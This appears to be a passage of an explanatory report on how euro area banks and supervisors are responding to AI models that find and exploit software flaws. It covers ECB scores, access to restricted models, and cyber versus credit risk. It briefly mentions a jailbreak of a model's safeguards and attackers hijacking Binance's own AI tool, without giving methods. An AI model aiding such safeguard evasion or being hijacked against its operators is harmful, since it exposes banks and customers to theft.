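Supervisors also expect banks to secure systems that they don't control. A bank can ask a large cloud company for faster patches, but it may be too small a customer to insist, and renegotiating a contract could take longer than the four months it had for the plan. DORA gives the bank some leverage by requiring the contract to include precise service targets and rights to inspect and terminate. Several banks could also press the same supplier together. Neither guarantees a quick patch, and Buch still holds each bank fully accountable for the risks of the services it outsources.

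Lawyers have also pointed out that several sets of rules apply at once. An AI tool that looks for intruders may have to read employees' messages or customers' account activity, which is subject to EU data protection law. The EU's AI Act may apply as well. Buch told banks to assess the benefits and risks of AI-based tools before using them and to keep people in charge, but she did not explain how to reconcile the laws. A&O Shearman recommends that banks cover data protection and the AI Act in the same assessment and document how they govern the tools. This should prevent a bank from buying a tool that it can't lawfully use, although it will take longer to start using one.

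## How well prepared are the banks?

Most large euro area banks have weaknesses in their technology or cyber defences that supervisors already know about. In 2026 the ECB found such weaknesses at 92% of the banks it assessed, and nearly three quarters of the banks got poor scores. A poor score doesn't mean an attack would succeed. Banks had to explain by the end of October what they would do about faster attacks, and in early December the ECB was still assessing their plans.

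### The 2026 scores

In the SREP, supervisors assess each bank yearly on its business model, governance, risks to capital, and access to cash and funding. Scores range from 1 (lowest risk) to 4 (highest). Operational risk, which includes cyber risk, is one of several risks to capital, so a bank with sound loans and plenty of cash can get a respectable overall score even if its cyber defences are poor.

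The 2025 results, which came five months before Anthropic announced Mythos, were similar. The average overall score improved slightly, from 2.6 to 2.5, but the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025) called on banks to fix known weaknesses in their cyber resilience and their arrangements with suppliers. *Supervisory Priorities for 2026*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, identified operational and technology risk as the weakest component, with shortcomings in cybersecurity, outsourcing and business continuity, which is a bank's ability to keep working when its systems fail.

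The ECB published the 2026 results on 19 November. The 92% and "nearly three-quarters" figures come from *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026), which appeared in the trade publication Risk.net the next day. "Poor" most likely means a 3 or a 4 on the ECB's scale.

In bank supervision, a deficiency is usually any point on which a bank falls short of the law or of what supervisors expect. It can be as minor as an out-of-date list of servers or as serious as a payment system without a working backup. The 92% is the share of banks with at least one deficiency, so a bank with one small deficiency counts as much as a bank with twenty serious ones. Inspectors who looked hard at a large bank's technology would probably find at least one. The scores are more worrying, because supervisors weigh how serious the problems are before they give a bank a 3.

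The ECB's formal response was milder than one might expect from these figures. According to Trend's *EZB* (2026), an Austrian news report on the results, the ECB imposed new qualitative measures on 78 banks, meaning instructions to fix something rather than demands for more capital. If supervisors assessed all of the roughly 110 banks, about 100 had technology weaknesses, and at least 20 of those received no new measure of any kind.

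Only 12% of the new measures concerned operational risk, compared with 33% for credit risk and 24% for internal governance. The ECB probably aimed so few at such a weak area because older measures already covered many of the weaknesses and the banks had not finished the work. Repeating those measures would then add little. Supervisors may also have relied on Buch's July letter to get the work finished.

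The total number of new measures fell by about half from 2025. This is poor evidence that banks improved, because the ECB has been concentrating on the most serious problems and would issue fewer measures even if the banks had not changed. Trend also reported that the ECB promised to follow up promptly on severe, persistent shortcomings and to take enforcement action against banks that do not fix them.

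The ECB (2026) kept capital requirements broadly stable for 2027, so it did not raise them for banks in general in response to the weak technology scores.

### What a score is worth against an attacker

When supervisors score a bank's technology risk, they look at whether the bank knows what software it runs, how it prioritizes patches, and whether it can restore its data. A bank that does these things badly will be slow to respond when someone publishes a serious software flaw, so a worse score should usually go with longer exposure.

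The score reflects both how much risk a bank faces and how well it controls that risk, so a worse score doesn't necessarily mean weaker defences. A bank with customers in thirty countries and hundreds of internet-facing systems could have excellent security staff and still score worse than a lender with a simple business.

Attackers also need only one way in. If a bank had 20,000 machines and installed critical patches on time on 99.9% of them, any supervisor would be pleased, but 20 machines would still be unpatched. Whether this matters depends on where those machines are and whether someone would notice an intruder in one of them. A yearly assessment of the whole bank can't go into that much detail.

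The yearly assessment starts largely from a bank's position at the end of the previous year, so much of the evidence behind the 2026 scores probably predates Mythos and doesn't show a sudden decline in April. The scores also can't reflect much of what banks promised in October, because the ECB published them only 19 days after the deadline.

Comparing banks' technology scores with the incidents they suffered over the next few years would show how well the scores have predicted trouble, but only supervisors have the data, because individual scores are confidential. As Elderson pointed out in June, no cyberattack had yet threatened the viability of a major bank, even though supervisors had been finding weaknesses for years. That suggests banks can survive many deficiencies when attackers are slow, but nobody has measured how many they can survive when attackers are fast.

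The staged attacks that DORA requires at selected banks should be a much better guide to how prepared banks are. Their results are confidential too, because a published list of successful break-ins would help criminals.

### The 2024 stress test

The nearest public equivalent is the ECB's first cyber resilience stress test, which it ran in 2024. Between January and July, 109 banks worked through a fictional scenario in which all preventive measures had failed and attackers had severely damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. The ECB tested how the banks would respond and recover, not whether they could keep attackers out.

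All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. They had to show how they would activate their crisis plans, inform customers and authorities, work out which services the attack had hit, and keep the essential ones going with workarounds until the systems were back. The ECB also required 28 of the banks to carry out an actual recovery of their systems and prove that it had worked, and supervisors visited them to check.

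The ECB concluded that banks had "room for improvement", starting with how they would keep their business running after a hack, according to Reuters' *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024). The banks had response and recovery frameworks, but the ECB wanted their plans to cover a wider range of attacks. It also wanted banks to meet their own recovery targets, properly assess their dependence on critical suppliers and adequately estimate what an attack would cost them.

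A bank may have a recovery target of four hours for payments. If copying the database back from the backup takes 20 hours, the bank cannot meet that target, and it may not find out until it tries. Only the 28 banks in the smaller group had to attempt a recovery. The other 81 described what they would do, which is a weaker test, particularly for banks that knew the scenario months ahead.

The ECB published no results for individual banks. It gave each bank its own feedback and used the findings in that year's SREP.

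Buch's letter told banks to address their outstanding findings, so some were still open in 2026. The ECB doesn't publish a list, but the open findings most likely concern business continuity and suppliers, which were among the problems in 2024 and again among the shortcomings in the 2025 SREP. These problems are also slow to fix. A bank can write a new crisis plan in a month, but replacing a database that takes 20 hours to restore can take years.

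The stress test remains more relevant than most evidence from before Mythos. It began with attackers already inside and the databases already damaged, so its results depend little on whether a human or an AI model broke in. Faster attacks make the scenario more likely and make banks' weaknesses in recovery matter more than they did in 2024.

The scenario is less realistic now in another respect, because each bank dealt with damage to its own systems and could assume that outside help was available. If an attack disabled a shared supplier, all its customers would need the same engineers at the same time. Many companies had been in that position during the CrowdStrike outage, a week before the results came out, but the ECB had designed the scenario long before the outage.

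### After the October deadline

In the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro area finance ministers on 9 November, Buch wrote that the ECB was "now assessing these plans". She didn't say how many plans it had received or complain that any were missing, and no count has appeared since. Probably no more than a handful of banks failed to send anything, since there was a fixed deadline and each bank has an assigned supervisory team, but sending a plan is little evidence that the plan is good.

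The ECB says the assessment aims to find areas for improvement and give the industry feedback on good practices. The ECB had apparently not finished comparing the plans by 7 December, when Seyfferth (2026), in *EZB prüft Banken-Pläne gegen Cyberangriffe mit KI*, reported that it was still evaluating them.

Five weeks is a short time to review about 110 plans, especially if supervisors check them against what they know about each bank. Suppose 80 banks promise to install critical patches within five days and 30 promise 20 days. Supervisors would then have to find out whether the 30 are careless, honest about their old systems, or counting from a different starting point. If they skipped this step, they would reward the banks that made the boldest promises.

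Feedback on good practices could also move banks towards the average. If the ECB tells them that most of their peers patch within five days, the slowest banks will have a reason to speed up, but a bank that had planned on two days might slow down. How quickly banks need to patch depends on how fast attackers move, which the average of 110 plans doesn't measure.

Supervisors have to inspect a bank to find out whether it is carrying out its plan, and they seem to intend to. By mid-November the ECB was preparing a wave of inspections over AI and fraud risks, according to *El BCE prepara una oleada de inspecciones a la banca* in the Spanish magazine Revista Ejecutivos. The magazine added that the ECB had spent months studying how banks were responding to models like Mythos. Inspectors can ask for the patch records of a named system, so it is much harder for a bank to overstate its preparedness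 to them than in a written plan.

### What the banks are doing

Little is public about how the banks are preparing, and much of what is public comes from supervisors. Banks have a good reason to keep quiet, since attackers could learn a bank's weaknesses from a detailed account of what it is fixing.

More than 90% of the banks under the ECB's supervision use AI tools and 85% use generative AI, which produces text, code or images, Buch noted in the ECB overview. Her examples of its use were fraud detection, credit assessment, document analysis and customer service. Fraud detection can catch a thief who has already got into a customer's account, but none of these uses finds flaws in the bank's software or installs patches. Each new tool is also more software to secure, and it often comes from an outside provider. Buch told the ministers that new technology could deepen banks' dependence on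 such providers, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Banche* reported. The EU's Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, gave the ministers much the same message at that meeting.

Money shouldn't be the main obstacle for the sector as a whole. Buch wrote that profitability had risen in recent years and that banks were paying out around half of their profits as dividends or share buybacks. In *EU/EEA banks continue to display resilience amid sovereign debt pressures* (2026), the European Banking Authority (EBA), one of the three ESAs, also found strong capital, liquidity and profitability, but called for vigilance about operational threats. Banks that pay billions to shareholders will find it hard to convince supervisors that they can't afford larger patching teams. Hiring those teams will be harder than funding them, because other banks, software makers and government agencies want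 the same specialists this year.

Spain's former savings banks chose to prepare together through their KPMG plan. The members of their association, CECA, range from CaixaBank, one of the largest banks in Spain, to Caixa Ontinyent, a local savings bank in the province of Valencia. A joint plan makes a lot of sense for the small members, which would otherwise each pay a consultant for nearly the same advice. They could also agree on common questions for the suppliers they share, and a supplier is more likely to answer an association than one small customer. But each bank still has to install its own patches. No details of the plan have surfaced, so it is unclear how far it goes beyond advice.

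Besides patching, AI may force banks to replace their encryption. El Plural's *España ante la amenaza de la IA* (2026) reported on 5 December that US warnings about AI's ability to break current encryption had sped up Spain's plans to renew the digital security of its public administrations. Banks encrypt nearly everything they send, and replacing that encryption would compete with the measures in the October plans for staff and budget.

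### Small banks

Neither the October deadline nor the 2026 scores covered the euro area banks that national authorities supervise directly, of which there are well over a thousand. The ECB calls these banks less significant institutions (LSIs) and reports on them separately, most recently in its *LSI supervision report 2026* (26 November 2026).

A small bank has fewer systems, its staff may know all of them, and an attacker who wants a large sum has better targets. That last advantage shrinks if AI lets a gang attack hundreds of small banks with the resources needed to attack one large one, which is roughly what happens in the mildest of the ESRB's scenarios. A small bank may also have only two or three security staff, with none working at night.

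Many small banks avoid the problem by not running their own technology. Germany's savings banks get most of theirs from Finanz Informatik, and its cooperative banks get theirs from Atruvia. A specialist company of that size can afford overnight staff, and each patch it installs protects hundreds of banks at once, but it is also a single target whose failure would affect all of them. Whether these banks are better prepared than a mid-sized bank with its own ageing data centre depends almost entirely on how good the shared provider is.

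Small banks are also harder to compare with one another, because different national authorities assess them. In a follow-up to a 2022 review of how supervisors assess technology risk in the SREP, the EBA (2026) found notable progress, driven largely by DORA, but said authorities still needed to do more and keep investing before supervision would be consistent and effective across the EU. Until then, two small banks with the same score in different countries may not have equally good defences, and a country may report few deficiencies because it has fewer inspectors who understand technology.

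### The December warning

Even a well-prepared bank has to wait for others, and by December they were being criticised too. On 3 December, Clancy reported a call on European authorities, including the ESRB and the ECB, for "quick and dirty" answers. The report also mentions the Dutch bank Rabobank and Italy's central bank, Banca d'Italia.

A quick and dirty answer is presumably one that banks can use within weeks, even if it is incomplete. Supervisors could, for instance, issue temporary guidance on which systems a bank may patch without the usual tests, or send out a short list each morning of the flaws that matter most to banks. The EU normally moves much more slowly. DORA began to apply more than two years after it was adopted. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete would double about five times in that period.

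Acting quickly also carries risks when every bank follows the same advice. If supervisors told 110 banks to disconnect a suspect supplier and were wrong, they would cause the kind of simultaneous outage they are trying to prevent. It would be safer to start with measures that are easy to reverse, such as sharing information, and leave orders that affect live payments for later.

The complaint in Clancy about poor patching by big technology companies is at least as important. A patch can be late, break something else, or fail to close the hole completely, so that the bank has to install a second one. In each case the bank stays exposed for longer, however good its own staff are. A bank that cuts its testing from ten days to three saves a week, but it loses more time than that if its supplier takes an extra month over the patch.

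European authorities can't do much about this quickly, because the ESAs have limited power over suppliers and the EU's stricter rules for software makers are still a year away. The ECB's comparison of the October plans could help, because banks that describe honestly what delays their patching will often have to name a supplier. If 60 banks name the same one, the ECB will have a much stronger case to put to that supplier than any single customer could make.

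## Do attackers or defenders gain more, and who can use the strongest models?

Attackers will probably gain more from AI than banks over the next few years, because they can use a new model as soon as they get hold of it, while a bank has to repair its systems without breaking them. Defenders could gain more later, since they can remove the flaws that attackers depend on. Euro area banks were at a further disadvantage in 2026 because for months they couldn't use a model that some of their US competitors were already using to look for flaws. In December it was still unclear whether any euro area bank had direct access to the model's latest version.

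### Why attackers may gain first

In its July note, the ESRB expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term. Models can do the most skilled and laborious parts of an attack, so people who couldn't have attacked a bank before can now threaten one. Banks get similar help, but after finding a flaw they still have to test changes, wait for suppliers and open-source maintainers, and work around old systems that are hard to secure.

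In an invented example, an attacker needs 20 days of technical work to find a flaw and build an exploit. A bank needs 10 days of technical work to find the same flaw and another 20 for approvals, tests and suppliers. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster, the attacker needs only 2 days, but the bank still needs 21 because the approvals, tests and suppliers take as long as before. Mistakes are also more serious for the bank, since a failed patch can stop payments, while a failed exploit wastes only a little computing time.

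The ESRB wrote that the models' defensive value will probably outweigh their offensive value in the long run, as happened with earlier technologies. It didn't name those technologies or say when defenders would gain the advantage, so this is more of an expectation than a finding.

### The case for defenders

Optimists point out that defenders own the code, so a software maker can scan a program before releasing it, with the complete source code and the help of the engineers who wrote it. An attacker often has only the finished product. Once customers have installed a good patch, attackers also can't use that flaw against them, however strong the attackers' model is.

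The maintainers of curl had used AI tools, including OpenAI's and AISLE's, to find and fix more than 200 bugs months before Mythos examined the code. According to CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks*, Mythos then found just one vulnerability they had missed. But curl has only about 170,000 lines of code and unusually diligent maintainers. Few of the programs a bank runs are likely to be in such good shape.

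Anthropic used the same reasoning when it gave Project Glasswing's members a head start, as its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic hopes the project will lead to "a permanent advantage for defenders".

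Those flaws still need fixing. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* reports that Anthropic said the bottleneck was now disclosure, verification and patching. Owning the code is also less of an advantage for banks than for software makers, because banks wrote only some of the programs they run.

Banco de España wrote in the spring that the balance between attack and defence "remains uncertain". It saw no evidence of an immediate systemic threat and warned against alarmism. At the time it had only Anthropic's own announcements to rely on, so its caution about Mythos has held up less well than its view that the balance is uncertain.

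### What would settle it

The ESRB accepts most of the argument that defenders will gain more in the long run, so the main disagreement is over how long the transition will last. That depends largely on whether defenders can fix flaws faster than new models find them.

Suppose the best current model can find 1,000 flaws in a widely used system, and the system's makers fix 100 a month. They would need ten months to clear the list, but if a stronger model comes out every five months and finds another 500, the list never gets shorter than 500 and the "transition" never ends. At 200 fixes a month, the makers would clear the original list in five months and each later batch in two and a half. After the first five months, attackers with the same model would find no unfixed flaws for about half the time.

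Researchers could check which of these is closer to the truth by running each new model on programs that defenders have already scanned and repaired. If each model finds fewer and less serious flaws than the last, the supply is running out. Mozilla's results with Firefox are mixed so far. Fewer bugs remained after each round, but the number found rose sharply with Mythos 5.2.

The most useful figure for banks would be the yearly change in their exposure windows. Supervisors could also track the share of attempted break-ins that succeed. A rise in attempts alone would show that attacks had become easier to launch, but not that defences were failing.

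Black-market prices for exploits would be another clue. They should rise if defenders are winning, because working exploits would be scarcer, and fall if AI is making exploits easy to build. However, reliable prices are hard to find, and a criminal who can build an exploit with AI has no need to buy one.

The 2026 figures on exploited flaws give some support to the ESRB's short-term view, since attackers used more flaws than the year before. The figures can't show what will happen once defenders have had the same tools for several years.

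### Differences between countries and between banks

The ESRB says that frontier models affect the asymmetries between attackers and defenders, between jurisdictions, and between institutions with ample resources and those without.

Most leading AI developers are in the United States or China. The ESRB names France's Mistral as the only prominent one based in the EU. Foreign governments can therefore decide whether a bank in Madrid may use a particular model, and the ESRB worries that they could use this as leverage. In its formal warning, the ESRB called for timely access for the whole EU. A deal that covered only some countries or some types of institution would give the banks it covered an advantage over others in the same market.

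Small banks are at a disadvantage wherever they are, because part of the cost of defence is fixed. The ESRB's examples are staff, dealings with regulators and licences for security tools. Keeping one analyst on watch around the clock takes about five full-time employees, whatever the bank's size.

If the minimum for adequate security were €5 million a year, a bank that earns 0.5% on €2 billion in assets would have to spend the equivalent of half its €10 million profit. A bank with €500 billion in assets and the same return makes €2.5 billion, so it could spend twenty times as much on security for the equivalent of only 4% of its profit.

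The ESRB attributes this gap to the other two. Cheaper attacks raise the minimum that every bank has to spend, and restrictions on the best models make good defences harder to get. The ESRB suggests extending the industry's existing joint initiatives to frontier models. If 50 small banks could share the whole €5 million, each would pay €100,000. The ESRB also warns that the weakest link could affect the stability of the whole system, so large banks have a reason to help too.

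### How European banks were left out

Project Glasswing began on 7 April with partners including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). JPMorgan Chase was the only bank Anthropic named. Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) reported that four other large US banks also had access, while senior European banking and regulatory sources knew of no European institution with access.

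On 16 April, an Anthropic executive said that UK financial institutions would get Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Ten days later, Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) cited unnamed sources who expected banks elsewhere in Europe to have it within days or weeks. The US government then intervened on national security grounds, according to Payment Expert (2026).

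Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said in April that it was right to limit access to Mythos for now, although everyone was trying to get it, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

OpenAI also restricted its strongest cyber models, through a programme called Daybreak, but it was quicker than Anthropic to include Europe. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes OpenAI's approach to the EU while Anthropic was still under pressure to widen access to Mythos. CPO Magazine reported that OpenAI would offer a comparable model to dozens of EU organisations.

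On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200. The new members came from more than 15 countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and three other EU states, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Anthropic didn't name the new members and emphasised sectors such as power, water and healthcare, so the expansion doesn't show that any euro area bank joined.

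The suspension came ten days later, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. On the evening of 12 June, the company received a US export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that it responded by switching both off for every customer. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It objected that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

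The ESRB's note, published on 7 July, attributes the suspension to the same export controls and describes Project Glasswing as "effectively halted", but that description was already out of date. Anthropic had announced on 26 June that it could restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the US lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Fable 5 returned to general use. Mythos 5 at first stayed limited to approved US organisations. The directive did not cover Anthropic's other models, so some Glasswing members may have kept the older Mythos Preview throughout.

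The ESRB's broader point, that EU institutions can't count on early access, holds up well. A European bank that relied on Mythos 5 for patching would have lost access to the model in one evening.

By mid-July, Anthropic had begun offering Mythos 5 outside the US, but large British lenders still had no date for access. A government adviser quoted by Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* said the few banks in Britain that had it were mainly the UK operations of US lenders. A bank's access could therefore depend on where its parent company was based.

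### Who in Europe has access in December 2026?

The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic first offered the agency access. Heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* attributes part of the delay to the terms, including how much access Anthropic itself would have to EU systems. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

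ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and in September it did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA's access doesn't let banks scan their own code. The Commission and ENISA are working on a blueprint for access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether banks will be able to use the platform.

Banks do have more options than they had in the spring:

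| Model or service | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Any paying customer | Safeguards pass many security questions to weaker models |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Security teams that Anthropic approves | Teams have to apply |
| Claude Security, which scans code with Mythos 5 | Anthropic's enterprise customers | Gives scan results, not free use of the model |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone who downloads it | Weaker than the best US models |

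Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the terms for Fable and Mythos and mentions no nationality requirement for applicants. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* describes the scanning service, which a European bank could probably use if it is already an enterprise customer.

No euro area bank has publicly confirmed direct access to Mythos 5.2, though some may have it and prefer not to say so. Anthropic largely decides who gets access, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described this ability to choose which defenders get the best tools as a new centre of power in cybersecurity.

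One way around it is to build a European model. BNP Paribas has been working with Mistral on an alternative to Mythos, according to TNW's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic's Mythos*, but neither company commented on the project and no test results are public.

### Preparing without Mythos

In his 13 May interview, published by the ECB as *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026), Elderson said that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction". He wanted banks to use the AI tools they already had to look for vulnerabilities, even minor ones, and to fix them right away. He also suggested watching how banks with access to Mythos changed their priorities.

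The curl result supports him, because the maintainers found more than 200 bugs without Mythos. Defenders also mostly need to find flaws, which weaker models do fairly well. The strongest models have had the clearest lead in writing working exploits, which attackers need. When a Glasswing partner such as Microsoft repairs its software, European banks get the patch too.

Lack of access is a bigger problem for a bank's own programs, because no Glasswing partner will scan them. A bank with a weaker model may also struggle to decide which flaws to fix first, since a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is dangerous. Elderson's advice to fix even minor flaws immediately avoids that decision, but a bank with a long backlog of patches can't follow it.

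### How attackers could catch up

Restricting the best models protects banks only until attackers get comparable ones. The ESRB expects that to happen eventually, through leaks, theft, independent development or open access. Anthropic estimated in spring that it would take six to twelve months, a figure also reported in TNW's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*, so attackers could have comparable models by now.

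Attackers can also try to get around the safeguards on a public model. Anthropic said in June that no tester had found a method that unlocked all of Fable 5's hacking skills, but that someone probably would eventually. The company keeps customer data for 30 days to detect and stop such attempts.

The developer of an open-weight model can't control who uses it. Anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't see what they use it for or take it back.

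The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to reduce this risk before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The new score was still well above the previous model's 33%.

The small loss makes sense if hacking skill comes largely from general programming skill. The ESRB notes that developers trained the first frontier models to write good code, not to find weaknesses in it. A developer that leaves hacking manuals out of the training data would still need to include programming material to sell a coding model. Attackers with enough expertise and computing power could also train the downloaded model on the material that Moonshot removed.

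A European bank can download the same model and scan its own code with it, and neither Anthropic nor the US government can switch it off. The model may be the best scanner available to a small bank that can't get Mythos, provided the bank has someone who can run it safely and fix the flaws it finds.

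## Is AI-driven cyber risk now larger than credit risk?

Credit risk is still much larger, measured by the money euro area banks can expect to lose in an average year. Bad loans cost them tens of billions of euros annually, while recorded losses from all cyberattacks, with or without AI, are a small fraction of that. But cyberattacks do damage much faster, and more bankers name them as a leading worry. It is unclear which risk could cause the worse single loss, because the record of very large cyber losses is short.

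Colliander wrote that credit losses were no longer the banks' greatest threat, but he didn't say which of these comparisons he meant. His source was about what bankers worry about, and that comparison supports his claim best.

### Losses in an average year

The expected yearly loss from an event is the size of the loss multiplied by the event's probability in a given year. A hypothetical bank with €100 billion of loans and a cost of risk (yearly provisions for credit losses as a share of loans) of 0.5% would lose €500 million a year to bad loans. A cyberattack that cost the bank €2 billion would have to happen once every four years on average, a yearly probability of 25%, to match that.

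If all 110 significant institutions faced this level of risk, about 27 would lose €2 billion to attackers every year. No euro area bank is publicly known to have ever lost that much in a cyberattack.

The ECB's *El BCE publica las estadísticas supervisoras sobre el sector bancario* (2026) reports that 2.18% of significant institutions' loans were non-performing in the first quarter of 2026, meaning roughly that the borrower was more than 90 days late or unlikely to repay in full. These loans grew by €7.92 billion, or 2.2%, in three months, but the ratio stayed the same because total lending grew slightly faster. These figures imply about €17 trillion of loans, of which about €365 billion were non-performing.

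Most of that €365 billion isn't a loss for 2026. Banks made provisions for many of the loans in earlier years and will recover part of the money. The cost of risk is the better yearly measure. It has been around half a percent for euro area banks in recent years, or about €85 billion a year on €17 trillion.

No comparable public total exists for cyber losses at euro area banks. The best-known worldwide estimate, from the International Monetary Fund's April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, is that financial firms had reported almost $12 billion in direct losses from cyber incidents since 2004. About $2.5 billion of that was from 2020 or later, or roughly $600 million a year. Euro area banks' yearly credit losses are therefore more than a hundred times the yearly cyber losses reported by financial firms worldwide.

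Actual cyber losses are certainly higher than the recorded figure, because firms don't report every incident and direct losses exclude lost customers and spending on security. But even if actual losses were ten times the recorded ones, and all of them fell on euro area banks, credit losses would still be more than ten times as large. AI-driven attacks would account for only part of the cyber total, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of their share.

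The comparison overstates the burden of credit losses in one respect, because banks charge borrowers for expected losses in advance. A bank that expects to lose 0.5% of its loans adds at least that much to its interest rates. Customers don't pay a visible premium for the chance that attackers will empty the bank's accounts. Unexpected losses are the main threat to a bank, and capital exists to absorb them.

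### The worst plausible loss

Average losses don't show how bad a rare year can be. Suppose the invented bank's credit losses reach €3 billion in the worst year of a century, during a deep recession. Suppose also that, leaving aside smaller attacks, it faces a 1% chance each year of a cyberattack that costs €6 billion.

| Invented bank | Credit losses | Cyber losses |
|---|---|---|
| Average over many years | €500 million a year | €60 million a year |
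| One-in-a-hundred-year event | €3 billion | €6 billion |
| Core capital left afterwards, from €8 billion | €5 billion | €2 billion |

Credit risk is more than eight times as large on average, but the cyberattack is the event that could make the bank fail. The €8 billion of starting capital assumes that the bank has €50 billion of risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones, and the same common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio as the sector. The ECB put that ratio at 15.99% in the first quarter. CET1 capital is mainly shareholders' money, which takes losses first.

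The ECB's requirements and guidance for 2027 total 11.3% on average, up from 11.2% in 2026, Trend reported. The invented bank would therefore have about €2.35 billion more than supervisors want. It would stay above 11.3% after a €2 billion cyber loss. The €3 billion credit loss would push it below that level, but a year or two of ordinary profits could bring it back above. Before counting any profit, the €6 billion attack would cut its ratio to 4%, below the legal minimum of 4.5%.

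The weak point of this example is the €6 billion loss, because it is hard to say how a bank of that size would lose so much in an attack. Thieves would have to move the money out through other banks, which can freeze it. In 2016, hackers tried to take almost $1 billion from the account of Bangladesh's central bank at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York but got away with $81 million, because banks along the way stopped most of the transfers. An attack that destroyed a bank's records could cost more than a theft, through compensation and lost customers, but no large bank has suffered one that would show how much it could cost.

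Bad loans have already caused extreme losses, as in Ireland, where the state put about €64 billion into its banks after the property crash. Centuries of bank failures show how much damage credit risk can do, while the argument that cyber risk could do more in an extreme case relies on scenarios such as the ESRB's. The record of bank failures should count for a lot, but it comes from a time when attackers had no frontier AI models.

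### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, November 2026). That is more than half of the cyber losses the IMF had counted for all financial firms over two decades. A model built on the earlier data would have made such a loss look almost impossible.

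How much AI contributed to the Binance hack is disputed. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation found the attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal said in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026) that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, and that the attackers could have done the rest without AI.

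If Segal is right, the Binance thieves used the victim's own AI as a way in. Buch warned in July about a different threat, attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster. The problem at Binance may be more urgent for banks that are adding AI tools to their systems.

The theft is also weak evidence of how cyber risk compares with credit risk at a bank. An exchange holds assets that a thief can move within minutes and that are hard to recover, and lending is not its main business, so theft is clearly a bigger danger to it than bad loans. A bank has its money in mortgages and company loans, which a hacker can't transfer to a digital wallet. When attackers tried to steal about €100 million from Crédit Mutuel Arkéa in November, they had to send it to other banks before they could convert it into cryptocurrency.

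### Speed, and what capital can't fix

Credit losses are usually preceded by warning signs. Banks move a loan to "stage 2" when its risk has risen significantly but the borrower hasn't defaulted. The ECB reported that 9.29% of loans were in stage 2 in the first quarter, down from 9.76% a year earlier. Over the quarter, the share rose from 9.03% to 9.13% for households and fell for companies. If a bank's share climbs for several quarters, its supervisor has time to make it set money aside.

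An attacker gives no such notice, and AI shortens whatever time is left to respond. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in just over five hours. Cyber risk clearly causes harm faster than credit risk, and this was already true before Mythos became known.

Bad loans can do more harm than a cyberattack, though more slowly. A bank may recover from an attack within a week, whereas bad loans can hold back its lending for years. According to Trend, the ECB warned that recent geopolitical shocks might take some time to show up fully in banks' balance sheets, so today's low share of bad loans is only moderate evidence that credit risk is low.

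Speed also matters because it changes which defences work. A bank absorbs loan losses with capital, which is the part of its funding that it doesn't owe to anyone. When a €10 million loan goes bad, the bank writes down the loan and its shareholders bear the loss, without depositors noticing. But capital is not a store of cash that the bank can spend on repairs during an emergency.

If attackers stop the same bank's payment system on a Friday morning, its customers can't pay their suppliers, even though the bank still has its €8 billion of capital and has so far lost almost nothing. Doubling the capital to €16 billion wouldn't get payments through, because the bank lacks a clean copy of its database and people who can restore it.

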